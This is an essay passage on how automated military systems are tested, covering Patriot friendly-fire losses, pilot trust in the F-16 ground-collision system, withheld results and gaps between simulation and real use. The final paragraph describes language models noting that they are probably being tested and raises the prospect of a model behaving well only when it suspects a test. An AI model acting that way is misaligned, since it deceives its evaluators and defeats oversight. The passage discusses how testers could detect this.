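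Yet the Army learned that something was wrong without running millions of trials. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it detected. The Defense Science Board adds that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, traced related communication problems back to tests in the early 1990s.

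The same faults appeared in the tests and in the war. The Army had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes. That assumption proved wrong, and Hawley says nobody had tested it. Crews had practised fixed drills and learned to trust the software. In the Tornado incident, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. A test of the radar and software alone could not have shown whether operators could catch the software's mistakes.

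The Defense Science Board also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, crews faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that automation would have made more sense under heavy attack, but that without one, crews were in no position to question the sensor data. Simulated missile attacks, however realistic, would have been the wrong test for the conditions in Iraq.

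No test before the war could have included the fault involved in the loss of the F/A-18, because it arose from a safeguard that commanders introduced during the war. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, they put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. Later, radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the units below were still in automatic mode, so one of the launchers fired as soon as it was ready. A quick simulator trial with crews might have revealed the flaw, but only if someone had thought to run one after the rule changed.

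When the Army tested new software in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were again common. The crews had not met the required training standard, so it was harder to tell how much of the problem came from the software. But the request to release the software mostly left out these problems with the crews.

Hawley is not a neutral observer, because he had warned against the automatic mode since 1992, and people remember warnings more easily when they come true. But the Defense Science Board investigated separately and also called for more operator control, though it acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

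### Trust in the F-16's ground-collision system

When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) calculates that the pilot has about 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G and returns control. It does not require the pilot's permission, because it exists partly for pilots who have lost consciousness.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system before the Air Force introduced it widely. Eleven marked on a graph how much they trusted it at the beginning and end of their experience with it. Most started out trusting it less than they thought its capability deserved, and ended only slightly below that level. But the graph compared trust with the pilots' beliefs about the system rather than its measured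 performance, so a pilot who overestimated the system could still have marked his or her trust as perfectly calibrated.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that these pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. Engineers had set the threshold for the automatic pull-up by having pilots fly towards the ground, pull up when they felt they had to, and rate their anxiety. The system therefore pulls up late enough not to interfere with normal flying. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned to make.

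Two arrowheads on the Auto-GCAS display move together as an automatic pull-up approaches, and some test pilots feared that other pilots would use them to fly closer to the ground. Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change how they flew. Koltai and colleagues warned that people who had helped develop Auto-GCAS might be biased in its favour, that interviews could not establish causes, and that operational pilots might react differently.

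In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) checked this by interviewing F-16 pilots during the system's first year in the study. Pilots generally trusted it appropriately and remained somewhat sceptical, much as the test pilots had. The researchers also found that the arrowheads could change how pilots flew on operations. They list this as an unanticipated finding, although the test pilots had argued about it. They were also surprised that activations did not lower pilots' opinion of the system. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

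The number of lives saved was harder to predict. Shapiro reports an Air Force forecast, based on past accident rates, that Auto-GCAS would save ten pilots over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. According to Asia Times, an Air Force Safety Center spokesman later told reporters that it had saved ten within a few years. The forecast was apparently too low. This may have been chance, or some pilots may have flown lower because they had the system, in which case it would sometimes have saved them from a danger it had helped to create. The number of saves can't show whether this happened, but records of how low pilots flew before and after they got the system might.

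Auto-GCAS is also well suited to testing. It has one narrow task, no adversary tries to deceive it, and engineers could safely repeat the dangerous situation hundreds of times. An agent that searches for missile launchers has none of these advantages.

### Results that outsiders never see

The public can read a summary of the Defense Science Board's Patriot investigation, but the full report is classified. Much of the information that would help in judging newer aircraft is also classified, including which side won the X-62A dogfights. There are good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials have withheld a result for those reasons or because it is embarrassing. One remedy is to let independent reviewers see the classified results and publish their judgement without the details.

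Many studies come from people with an interest in the outcome. QinetiQ reported on its own agents, CAE USA paid for the test of a trust rating that its staff had helped develop, and the Air Force funded the research on trust in Auto-GCAS. Their findings may still be correct. Developers often know a system's faults best, and QinetiQ published a fault in its own system. But developers also choose the scenario, the opponent and the measure, so they can favour their system without misreporting any results.

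Unpublished failures can mislead readers even when every published study is honest. Suppose 20 teams test the same display, which has no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will find a significant effect by luck. If only that team publishes, the display will appear to have a perfect record. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin, so others can see which results are missing. Military researchers could do the same, on a classified register if necessary.

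Readers also need to know how many attempts produced a count such as Lockheed's 27 infrared intercepts. The Air Force had a similar problem with Auto-GCAS, a programme it halted in the 1990s. Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found that the earlier study lacked denominators, so he collected flying hours to go with the accident reports. He concluded that the technology could address more than three-quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft.

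A learned agent may also respond to differences between a test and real use that its engineers have not noticed. For example, if every simulated fight begins ten kilometres from the opponent, the agent may learn to fight well only when it starts at that distance. This can happen without the agent detecting that it is in a test. Engineers can look for such differences by training a simple program to tell simulated inputs from recorded flight data. If the program succeeds, the agent could pick up the same clues. Hobbs and colleagues also fitted monitoring software to their simulation results and then tried it on data from the real flight. The software measures how far a situation differs from the simulated ones, so it could warn an operator when the earlier tests no longer apply.

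Language models are harder to test in simulation because they can reason about the situation described to them. Developers have reported models writing during a test that they were probably being tested. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would pass every test it recognised. There is no public evidence that an air-combat agent has done this, and one that receives only positions and speeds has little information for recognising a test. But a language model that planned missions would read orders, dates and place names, and an invented country would be enough to reveal an exercise. Testers could give it disguised orders from past operations alongside invented ones, and check whether its plans become riskier when the orders look real.
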